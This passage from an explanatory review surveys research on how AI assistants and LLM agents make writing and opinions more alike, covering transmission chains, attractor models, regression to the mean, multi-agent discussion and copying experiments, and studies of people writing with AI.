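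**From the user to other people.** People pass ideas on to each other through the ordinary copying, choosing and retelling that researchers have long studied. But they can also copy each other's way of using assistants. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users, where less successful users imitate more successful ones' choice of model and the general directions they give it. If real users behave like this, selective copying could narrow the range of models and prompts in use, even if each model reconstructs whatever its users type.

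The account that explains one step may therefore not explain the next. An experiment in which assistants rewrite essays tests the second step and cannot show how the rewritten essays affect readers.

### Broadcast

A thousand students can also end up with the same paragraph in a simpler way. They all ask the same assistant, get much the same answer, and use it unchanged. This is broadcast, in which many people take the same output from one source without choosing among variants.

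Broadcast resembles what Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman called one-to-many transmission, in which a teacher or other authority supplies everyone's version. *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission* (Seki and Ihara, 2012) found that whether such a figure speeds up cultural change depends on the innovation. In a hypothetical group of 25 people, one person had just made an innovation. If people tended to keep it longer than the existing version, it eventually reached everybody 23% of the time when learners copied one another, but only 6% of the time when they all copied a teacher. If people tended to abandon it sooner, the figures were 2.4% and 2.9%. With a teacher, the innovation's success depended less on people's tendency to keep it. By analogy, an assistant could make an argument common even if few people would have picked it from a list.

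Unlike a teacher, an assistant draws its words partly at random and seldom gives two users identical text. When people paste in its answers, their texts vary as much as the answers do, so broadcast homogenizes a group only if the answers are more alike than the texts the group would have written itself.

Broadcast and reconstruction can both bring users close to the model default, and neither depends on the number of users. They differ in whether a user's starting point affects the result. In reconstruction, an assistant reworks a student's draft or partly persuades her with an argument, so the result still depends partly on what she wrote or believed before. Her starting point has no effect in broadcast, as when she asks a question that includes none of her own writing or views and pastes in the answer.

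### How far users move

The earlier rule for moving users part of the way to an assistant's position makes these differences measurable. Acerbi and de Courson represent a steady tendency in the same way and apply it at every step. If *a* is the assistant's position and *s* is the strength of the pull, a user at *x* moves to

*x′* = *x* + *s*(*a* − *x*)

Now suppose that *s* is 0.3 instead of 0.5, as it was in the earlier example, and *a* is still 0.2. A firm opponent at -0.8 is 1.0 away from the assistant and so moves 0.3, to -0.5. An undecided user at 0 moves to 0.06, and a firm supporter at 0.9 moves down to 0.69.

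| | Opponent | Undecided | Supporter | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | -0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| Pull toward 0.2 | -0.5 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 1.19 |
| Common shift of 0.05 | -0.75 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| Verbatim adoption | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The pull reduces the range by 30%. A common shift of 0.05 raises the average by the same amount as the pull but does not change the range, so the two cannot be distinguished from averages alone. The direction of individual moves does differ, because under the pull the supporter becomes less supportive even though the group's average moves in favour. If everyone gets the same answer by broadcast and adopts it verbatim, all the differences disappear at once.

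Partial adoption is harder to recognise. If 30% of a large group adopt the assistant's position completely, regardless of their earlier views, and the rest ignore it, the group's average moves as far as it would if everyone moved 30% of the way. But most people haven't moved at all, and the others are all at the assistant's position of 0.2. Researchers need to see each person's answers before and after to notice this.

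With repeated use, each change should be smaller than the last, as Acerbi and colleagues found. The opponent moves 0.30 the first time, 0.21 the second and 0.147 the third. After ten uses, only 3% of the original range is left. That figure holds only if the pull never weakens and nothing else influences these people, which is unrealistic. If friends and experience draw each user back toward their original view about as strongly as the assistant draws them away, the range settles at roughly half its original size.

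### When noise looks like attraction

The formula can't be tested just by asking people for their opinions before and after they use an assistant and checking whether those with extreme views have moved toward the middle. They probably will have, even if the assistant had no effect, because of regression to the mean. An answer on a scale reflects a person's settled view plus whatever happened to affect them at that moment, such as mood or a misread question. The most extreme answers are disproportionately ones that these chance influences made more extreme, so the same people's next answers will tend to be closer to the middle.

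The effect can be as large as the pull in the example. Suppose a group's average answer is 0 and 30% of the variance in its answers is noise. People who first answered 0.9 will answer 0.63 on average the second time, even though none of them has changed their mind. Fitting the formula to these answers would give a pull of 0.3 toward the group's average.

*The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* (Yu and Chen, 2015) shows how easily this effect misleads researchers. Yu and Chen asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, they told the student that the average rating from other students was on the screen, but hidden inside a black box. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that they had moved toward the group's ratings, which they had never seen (*p* < 0.001). For three-quarters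 of the faces, the computer had set the hidden rating above or below the student's own. A face that a student had rated very high was therefore more likely to have a lower group rating, and its second rating was likely to be lower anyway because of regression to the mean.

The false conformity disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings, and also when they included the first rating in the statistical model. They also suggest a control group, which in a study of assistants would answer the same questions twice but write without help in between. Chance affects both groups alike, so only the additional movement among the assistant's users counts as evidence that the assistant pulled their answers.

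Comparing the spread of the whole group before and after avoids part of the problem. Noise moves some answers toward the middle and others toward the extremes, so it doesn't change the standard deviation if the amount of noise stays the same. It can still make a real loss of spread look smaller. If people's settled views have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise has one of 0.3, a 30% loss of spread in their views appears as only a 21% loss in their answers. A control group is useful here as well, because people may answer more carefully the second time, which would reduce the spread even if the assistant had no influence.

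### Predictions

The table applies these differences to studies of AI assistants. It describes pure cases, but real cases will often be mixtures. "Group size" means the number of people whose versions a user can see and choose from, which may be far smaller than the assistant's total number of users.

| What researchers vary or measure | Selective copying | Reconstruction | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
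| Change from one version to the next | Small, and similar in size everywhere | Usually large far from the attractor and small near it | Complete replacement by the source's version |
| Larger group | Settles faster | No effect | No effect |
| No choice between versions | Convergence stops | Convergence continues | Convergence continues |
| Different starting points | Separate groups may settle on different forms | Versions approach the same form but keep traces of their origin at first | Starting points leave no trace |
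| Repeated use | Favoured versions gradually become more common | Differences shrink a little more each time | No further convergence after the first use |

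## Experiments on AI models without people

A transmission chain with only AI models isolates the effect of reconstruction, because no person chooses, edits or misremembers the texts. If texts that start out very different end up alike, the models' changes are the cause.

Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield published an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They had ChatGPT summarize stories that psychologists had already sent along chains of people, then summarize its own summaries. Like the people, it tended to keep negative details, details about threats and social relationships, and details that fit gender stereotypes. Later experimenters set out to measure what a text tends to become once most of the original is gone, which counting the surviving details does not show.

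### The telephone game

The method comes from Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They took 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments and passed each along chains of 50 steps. At every step, a fresh copy of the model received the previous text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. They used six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Newer models have since surpassed all six. A program scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

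One starting text was a Vietnam veteran's angry letter to an acquaintance who had falsely accused the veteran of lying and sneered at their service. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the letter was shorter and calmer but still ended the friendship for much the same reasons. After 50 rounds of "inspiration", it had become an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships, and after 50 continuations, it was a farewell to a beloved friend who had died.

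To measure these pulls, Perez and colleagues plotted the final score of each chain against its initial score and fitted a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

The slope *s* shows how much of the initial difference between texts remains after 50 steps, from none at *s* = 0 to all of it at *s* = 1. The attractor's strength is therefore 1 − *s*. Its position is the score *x* that the chain would leave unchanged. This score satisfies *x* = *I* + *sx*, where *I* is the intercept, so *x* = *I*/(1 − *s*).

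Suppose *I* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from -1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and has a strength of 0.8. A very negative text that starts at -0.9 ends at -0.08, and a very positive one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.28, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.8 to 0.36. This is the earlier rule for users whom an assistant pulls part of the way toward its own position, with a pull of 0.8.

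But that pull is the result of 50 steps. If each step removed the same share of the remaining distance, that share would be only about 3.2%, because 0.968 to the 50th power is about 0.2. A bias this small would be easy to miss in a test of single answers. One-step tests can even rank models wrongly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's after nine.

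Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell almost to zero. They were also stronger for open-ended tasks. They were about 0.2 to 0.4 stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, and in between when models took inspiration from it.

Some of this strength may come from the design. Perez and colleagues picked starting texts that covered the full range of scores, including the extremes. A text can score as extremely positive partly because of a few words that the scoring program weighs heavily, and a faithful paraphrase that replaces those words will score closer to the middle, which is again regression to the mean. In the "continue" task, each model also passed on only its continuation, so the original text was gone after the first step. The comparison between tasks is better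 supported than the strengths themselves, because a further experiment gave Llama 3 8B the same task each time and varied only how much change was permitted, from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction was again stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length.

That fits the idea of a model default, since the model has to fill in more when the user specifies less. It may also explain why a higher temperature strengthened attraction in these chains when the task was to rephrase or take inspiration. This result is surprising because a low temperature makes a model's answers to one question more alike. Perez and colleagues suggest that more random word choice makes the output depend less on the source text and more on the model's own tendencies.

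GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. When two models alternated in a chain, the attractor usually lay between the two models' own attractors. For both Llama 3 models, the distribution of positivity ended up with two peaks. A straight-line fit can give only one attractor, which may fall between the peaks, where few texts end up.

### Pictures and captions

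In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had two AI models repeatedly turn text into a picture and back again. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a description, and LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words for the next round. The researchers started from 100 deliberately varied prompts and ran each at seven temperatures, for 700 runs of 100 rounds each. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

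Many unrelated runs ended with the same few scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". A higher temperature made the descriptions change more from round to round, but the same groups appeared at every temperature. Runs also ended in clusters of similar images when the researchers combined four image generators with four captioning models. The captioning model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the image generator for 0.2%.

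Hintze and colleagues describe the endpoints as nearly identical, which seems too strong. Their groups include "sports and action imagery" and "domestic scenes and food imagery", both of which are broad, and their sorting procedure will divide any collection into groups. Lighthouses kept appearing in runs that had begun with something else, which is better evidence of an attractor. The wording of the instructions may also have been a factor of attraction, alongside whatever the models had learned in training. LLaVA had to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which probably favours dramatic light and grand rooms over ordinary scenes such as car parks.

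### Whether different models give the same answers

If each company's model had its own attractor, a population using several models would converge on several forms instead of one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another program assigns to texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

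When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. For 79% of requests, the average similarity between a single model's answers was above 0.8. The average between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used some of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary iPhone case.

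Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better baseline. Answers to unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but much less than one would conclude from the raw numbers.

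The reanalysis makes the models' agreement on the time metaphor look greater in one way. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% included a river and only 3.3% included weaving. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it is an extreme example. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a popular human metaphor.

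Only a comparison with people can settle that. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave standardized creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after Wenger and Kenett controlled for the structure of the answers. No one has yet made the same comparison for the time metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers, but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

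If this result holds for current models, spreading users across several companies would preserve less variety than one might hope. Changing the request preserves more, at least by some measures. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of answers that the researchers could not classify roughly doubled.

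### Discussions between agents

A model can also have a default opinion, which it gives when nobody assigns it a view. Suppose a researcher tells one AI agent to argue that climate change is unimportant and another to argue the opposite, and by the end both say it is important. The second agent's arguments may have persuaded the first, or the first may have returned to the model's default.

To separate these causes, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements, such as "Vaccinations are necessary for public health" and "Pizza is better than sushi". Both agents in a pair ran on the same model. Each began with an assigned opinion between -2 (strongly disagree) and 2 (strongly agree), and they exchanged arguments for five rounds. After each round, the researchers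 asked both agents to rate the statement and its negation.

Real interaction should move the agents toward each other. In the model that Brockers and colleagues fitted to the data, the expected shift from interaction for an agent at *xᵢ* who talks to one at *xⱼ* is

α*e*^(−*t*/τ)(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)

where α is the strength of the influence, *t* the round, and τ how slowly the influence fades. If two agents both start at -2, the difference is zero, and interaction predicts no movement at all. If they nonetheless both move toward 2, the likely cause is topic bias, a pull toward the model's default on that subject.

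Two other biases can look like persuasion. An agent with an agreement bias tends to agree with whatever statement it receives, so it may accept both that pizza is better than sushi and that it isn't. Agents with an anchoring bias stay close to the first opinion either of them expressed.

Topic bias explained more of the changes than any other factor in all six models. Opinions usually settled after one or two rounds, and agents far from the attractor moved further than those near it, the pattern that convergent transformation produced in the 2021 simulations. On questions with a scientific consensus, the attractor lay near the consensus, and on matters of taste it was closer to neutral. The agreement bias was strong in Llama, reversed in Qwen, and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast.

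Interaction tended to have a larger effect than topic bias in those last two models, which were the most capable of the six. This could mean better models respond more to arguments. But their agents also changed their opinions least, and the opinions of Grok agents hardly moved closer together. Brockers and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

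Critics have called attraction theory circular, an objection this experiment largely avoids. Brockers and colleagues measured each model's default opinion separately, by asking for its opinion without assigning it one, and the attractors generally lay close to these answers. They also deliberately shifted the attractors by training copies of Mixtral further on Telegram messages about climate change, including some that rejected the scientific consensus. The attractors moved toward the opinions in those messages.

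However, a shared default does not always lead to agreement. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) let 1,000 agents choose whom to talk to about a political issue. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party politics, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion. Most of the others divided into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp, and agents increasingly talked to those who already agreed with them.

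The model's default political lean still affected the sizes of the camps. When Piao and colleagues paired agents who held the same opinion, right-leaning pairs sometimes switched to the left after a single exchange, but left-leaning pairs never switched to the right, so the left-leaning camp ended up larger. The researchers then made agents check their statements and rewrite any that contradicted their current opinion, and the two camps became about equal in size. This check must have weakened the pull of the default, because it discards many of the statements through which an agent would drift toward it. The camps survived, so the division did not depend on the model's political lean.

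Convergence can also depend on how many others each agent reads. In a preliminary simulation, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*) had groups of ten agents write stories based on each other's earlier ones. The stories converged faster when every agent read all the others' stories than when each read only its neighbours'. When the researchers told agents to be as different as possible, the stories no longer grew steadily more similar.

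### Agents that copy each other

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the models would read and what they had to do with it. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed a case that nobody had designed. In May and June 2026, thousands of AI agents that kept no memory between runs wrote notes for each other on a small public wiki. The record contains every note and what was visible on the wiki when an agent wrote it.

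Each new agent mostly followed what it could already see when choosing a page, a username and its wording. If a page made up a fifth of the list of recent edits, the next agent chose it about a fifth of the time. Usernames such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08" consisted of pieces that earlier agents had used, and only 6% of the pieces in usernames were new. A simple simulation reproduced how often each piece occurred. Its agents invented 7% of the pieces and copied the rest from recent names, without favoring any name or any successful agent.

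For wording, De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 cases in which two forms compete, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task, or "deadline" and "horizon". They described the probability that an agent writes form A as

*P* = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among the examples on the page. The two μ terms, called floors, represent the agent's own habits. If the page contains only form B, then ρ is 0 and the agent still writes A with probability μ_A. If the page contains only A, the agent still writes B with probability μ_B. The rest of the time the agent copies, choosing each form with probability equal to its share of the examples.

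The two floors together averaged 0.09 for names the agents had coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typing habits, such as capital letters or commas in large numbers. The agents therefore copied in 72% to 91% of cases. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that copying explains most of what this population did, and that whoever writes first can set the convention for a newly coined term.

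The equation also determines what happens if the process goes on for a long time. The following is a derivation from it, not something that anyone observed on the wiki. Suppose that at each step a new set of notes replaces the old one. The share of form A stops changing when *P* equals ρ:

ρ = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Subtracting ρ from both sides leaves 0 = μ_A − (μ_A + μ_B)ρ. The copying term drops out, and the long-run share of form A is μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B). If the floors are 0.20 and 0.03, agents copy 77% of the time, but form A still reaches a share of 0.20/0.23, or 87%, even if no agent used it at first.

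The table shows the expected share of form A for three pairs of floors when everyone starts with form B.

| Floor for A | Floor for B | After 1 step | After 5 | After 20 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 20% | 63% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 2% | 10% | 32% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.115 | 0.115 | 12% | 36% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The ratio of the floors determines where the population ends up, and their sum determines how quickly it gets there. In the second row, agents copy almost 98% of the time, but habit still determines the outcome. Copying in proportion doesn't favor either option, so even a small bias can determine the result, as weak convergent transformation did in the 2021 simulations. The formula here is the telephone-game formula with *I* equal to μ_A and a strength of μ_A + μ_B, except that it describes one step instead of 50.

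On a real wiki page, however, old notes stay where they are, so each new one changes the shares only slightly. By the same equation, when a page with *n* examples gains another, the expected distance from the long-run share shrinks by a fraction (μ_A + μ_B)/(*n* + 1). With floors that add up to 0.23, a page has to grow about twentyfold to halve the distance, and with 0.09 more than two-thousandfold. Agents typically edited a page for only about an hour, so most pages would have kept much of their early wording. This agrees with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that pages were fairly consistent within themselves but differed from one another.

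The estimates may exaggerate copying, because agents on the same page often had the same task and could have used similar words without reading each other's notes. De Marzo and colleagues know what was visible to each agent but not what it actually read. The copying was also not fully selective, because agents took forms in proportion to how common they were and did not favour the more useful ones. Still, the case shows that models mostly reuse other agents' text when it is in front of them, so reconstruction is not the only way they come to write alike.

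### Models as stand-ins for people

These experiments don't show that anyone's beliefs changed, because people only wrote starting texts or served as a comparison. Brockers and colleagues define an agent's opinion as an average of the ratings the model is likely to give after a particular prompt. Researchers can assign this opinion in a paragraph, and it disappears when the conversation ends. People, by contrast, have convictions formed over years and friends who would notice a change, and they may distrust an argument because a machine wrote it.

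Models could still be useful stand-ins for people if they changed ideas the way people do, but the evidence is mixed. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), a review of research on cultural evolution, notes that many biases found in human chains also appear when models summarize the same stories. The review suggests that models learned these biases from human writing, which would mean they operate outside the laboratory too. But *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024) found that people invent more than ChatGPT does when retelling, and that some switch to another character's point of view partway along a chain. A person between two models might therefore restore some of the variety that the models remove.

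The length of the chain also matters. In the illustrative telephone game, 50 uninterrupted steps removed 80% of the differences between texts. At the same rate per step, a student who runs a draft through an assistant twice would lose about 6% of what distinguishes it from other drafts, and the student can still change the text back.

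## Controlled experiments on writing and ideas

People can reject, edit or ignore what an assistant writes, but the models in the telephone game had to pass something on. Experimenters have therefore compared people who write with an assistant to people who write alone. If the assisted texts are more alike than the unassisted ones, the cause could be copying, broadcast or reconstruction, depending on what the participants did with the assistant's words.

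### The early experiments

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI. Compared with stories by people who wrote alone, they rated novelty 5.4% higher when writers could get one idea and 8.1% higher when writers could get up to five. Writers who had scored low on a test of verbal creativity gained the most.

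The assisted stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

This experiment mostly concerns reconstruction by people, since the writers had to turn a short premise into a story. Some writers may still have copied GPT-4's plot and supplied only the sentences. The assisted stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were, but Doshi and Hauser compared each assisted story with the idea its writer had received, and each unaided story with a random idea on the same topic. The 5% difference is therefore evidence that writers used the ideas they received, not that GPT-4 drew them all toward the same story. There is also no sign that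 choosing between ideas caused the convergence, since stories were no more alike when writers could request up to five ideas than when they could request only one. This comparison is weak, however, because writers who could request five ideas requested only 2.55 on average.

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 experienced writers produce 300 short argumentative essays. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When writing with a model, they could request five possible continuations at any point and accept, edit or reject them. The researchers recorded every keystroke, so they could tell which words came from the model. About a third of the final text came from the model in both assisted groups.

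Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Padmakumar and He used another model to summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped. The overlap was 0.154 for unaided essays, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Both models ran at the same fairly high temperature, so the difference is probably due to InstructGPT's tuning. InstructGPT's five continuations also overlapped more with each other than GPT-3's did (0.20 compared with 0.11).

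The sentences that people typed themselves did not become more uniform. In those sentences, people repeated five-word phrases about as often as unaided writers did, and their own key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The similarity came from the suggestions they accepted, as expected from copying or broadcast. Broadcast seems the better description, because the five suggested continuations were nearly identical and gave writers little choice. The experiment found no evidence that reconstruction by people made their writing more alike, but it covered only essays that took about 15 minutes each.

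Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then write an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the emails, which contained few cultural references, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, so the suggestions must have affected how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

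The suggestions made Indian texts more like unaided American ones, American texts slightly more like unaided Indian ones, and texts within each country more alike. A pull toward a generic style, closer to American writing than to Indian writing but different from both, would explain these effects better than a pull toward ordinary American writing, which would not account for all of them.

The essays on Diwali show how this happens. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, honouring cows and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted writer chose the same festival, but GPT-4o's default suggestions supplied much of the detail, including family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". On average, accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' texts and 42% of the Americans', and participants altered or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in about 60% of tasks. The experiment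 therefore mainly concerns copying, with some reworking. Unlike Padmakumar and He, Agarwal and colleagues did not check whether the writers' own sentences had changed.

### How large the effect is

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at *d* = 0.334, which means that assisted work was on average a third of a standard deviation more similar than unaided work. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a random assisted text is more similar to the rest of its group than a random unaided text is to its own group about 59% of the time. With no effect, it would be 50%.

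*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker for more open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. In the telephone game, open-ended tasks strengthened attraction because the model was the one choosing what to write, and it followed its defaults. A person with the same freedom can come up with ideas the assistant would not.

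Dolan also reports that in a few studies the similarity persisted when people moved on to new tasks without AI. If larger studies confirm this, pasted text cannot fully explain the similarity. People would have to carry something over from the assistant, such as a kind of idea or a way of approaching the problem, and rebuild it in new material.

Seeing AI ideas can make people's ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants read example ideas before thinking of new uses for an object. When many of the examples came from AI, participants' ideas became more diverse, and the average creativity of those ideas did not change. The AI examples were mixed with human ones, so they may have added possibilities that the human examples lacked. Participants also still had to come up with their own ideas. When an assistant writes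 the answer, the user doesn't see human examples alongside it or have to come up with an idea.

Incentives also matter. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. Most people with access asked it for at least one complete draft, and the drafts were very similar, with many stories opening with "I woke up". This would have been a case of broadcast if everyone had submitted a draft unchanged, but people edited the drafts or asked for changes, and their final texts were nearly as varied as those of people who wrote alone, though still more alike on most measures.

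Jo and Raghavan also promised some participants a bonus for being more original than others and the rest a bonus for technical quality. Those rewarded for originality kept less AI text word for word, and their pitches were more varied. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference could be due to chance. How much people copy therefore depends partly on how they are rewarded. Participants who knew the AI tools best relied on them more and produced more uniform texts.

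### Who plans and who writes

If a person supplies the plot and an assistant writes the story, any similarity in plot must come from the person. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) divided the work this way in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of 285 students. Each student wrote a 1,000-word story alone and then, on another day, one with ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements for the second story. The table shows how similar the stories were to their group's average in meaning and genre.

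| Who did the work | Similarity in meaning | Similarity in genre |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student planned, AI drafted and edited | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and AI shared every stage | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| AI did everything, student approved | 0.779 | 0.592 |

In the last arrangement, students could not contribute ideas, so the result was close to pure broadcast. When students planned the stories, the genres were as varied as in unaided writing, but similarity in meaning still rose nearly half as much as under broadcast. The assistant made the stories more alike even though it worked from a different plan each time, as would be expected from reconstruction by the model. All students wrote alone first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference from unaided writing, but this does not affect the comparison between the three AI arrangements.

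*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* supports the importance of planning. It examined 427 stories written in stages by people, AI or both. Stories made entirely by AI were more creative but less diverse than those made entirely by people. When one person made the plan and AI did every later stage, diversity increased and creativity did not fall. Diversity increased much less when a person wrote the first draft from an AI plan or only reviewed drafts. Having a person make the revisions also increased diversity, but it made the stories less creative.

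The AI agents in these chains tended to keep and elaborate what they received, while people more often removed or transformed it. The stories written entirely by AI were alike mainly because the agents began with similar plans, not because later agents made the stories more similar. An assistant may therefore make stories more alike when it starts from a blank page than when it gets a detailed plan.

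### What the similarity scores can miss

Most of these results depend on embeddings, which mix topic, tone, wording and argument, so two essays that reach opposite conclusions can still score as similar. Jo and Raghavan point out that the individual numbers in an embedding have no clear meaning and researchers can choose from many embedding programs. Padmakumar and He measured shared words or phrases, which is easier to interpret but misses cases where essays express the same idea in different words. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that both kinds of measure neglect an essay's structure, such as how deeply it develops an argument.

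Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare. Agarwal and colleagues compared texts in pairs, whereas Hosanagar and Ahn compared each story with the average of the others, which gives higher numbers because averaging cancels out individual peculiarities. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and every pair has a similarity of *s*. In a large group, the average embedding then has a length of about √*s*, and the similarity between one text and that average is

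*s*/√*s* = √*s*

A pairwise similarity of 0.48 would therefore appear as about 0.69. Hosanagar and Ahn's 0.647 and 0.779 correspond to pairwise similarities of about 0.42 and 0.61. For the same stories, the rise is about 0.19 on the pairwise scale, compared with 0.13 on theirs.

As with opinions, researchers can't tell from a higher average whether everyone shifted partway or a few people shifted completely, unless they have each text from before and after the assistant changed it.

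### Models that revise finished essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, obtained such before-and-after pairs, but first studied how people use assistants when left to themselves. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they wished. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and used the assistant mainly for information or advice, or not at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

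Another model classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI, in relative terms (a rise from 30% to 51%, for example, would be about this large). When Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the essays' embeddings, heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from those of people without AI, which were widely scattered. Lighter users' essays were scattered in much the same way as the unaided ones. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as other participants were.

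Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the neutral essays did not convey what their writers thought. This may be right, but they did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand. Participants were randomly given access to the assistant but chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write. Co-writing can also change opinions, so some writers may have come to agree with their neutral essays. The study is also an ambiguous test of the two accounts, because some heavy users requested an entire essay while others had the assistant extend their own ideas.

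In the revision study, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection by deciding what the models would do. They used 86 essays that university students had written for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

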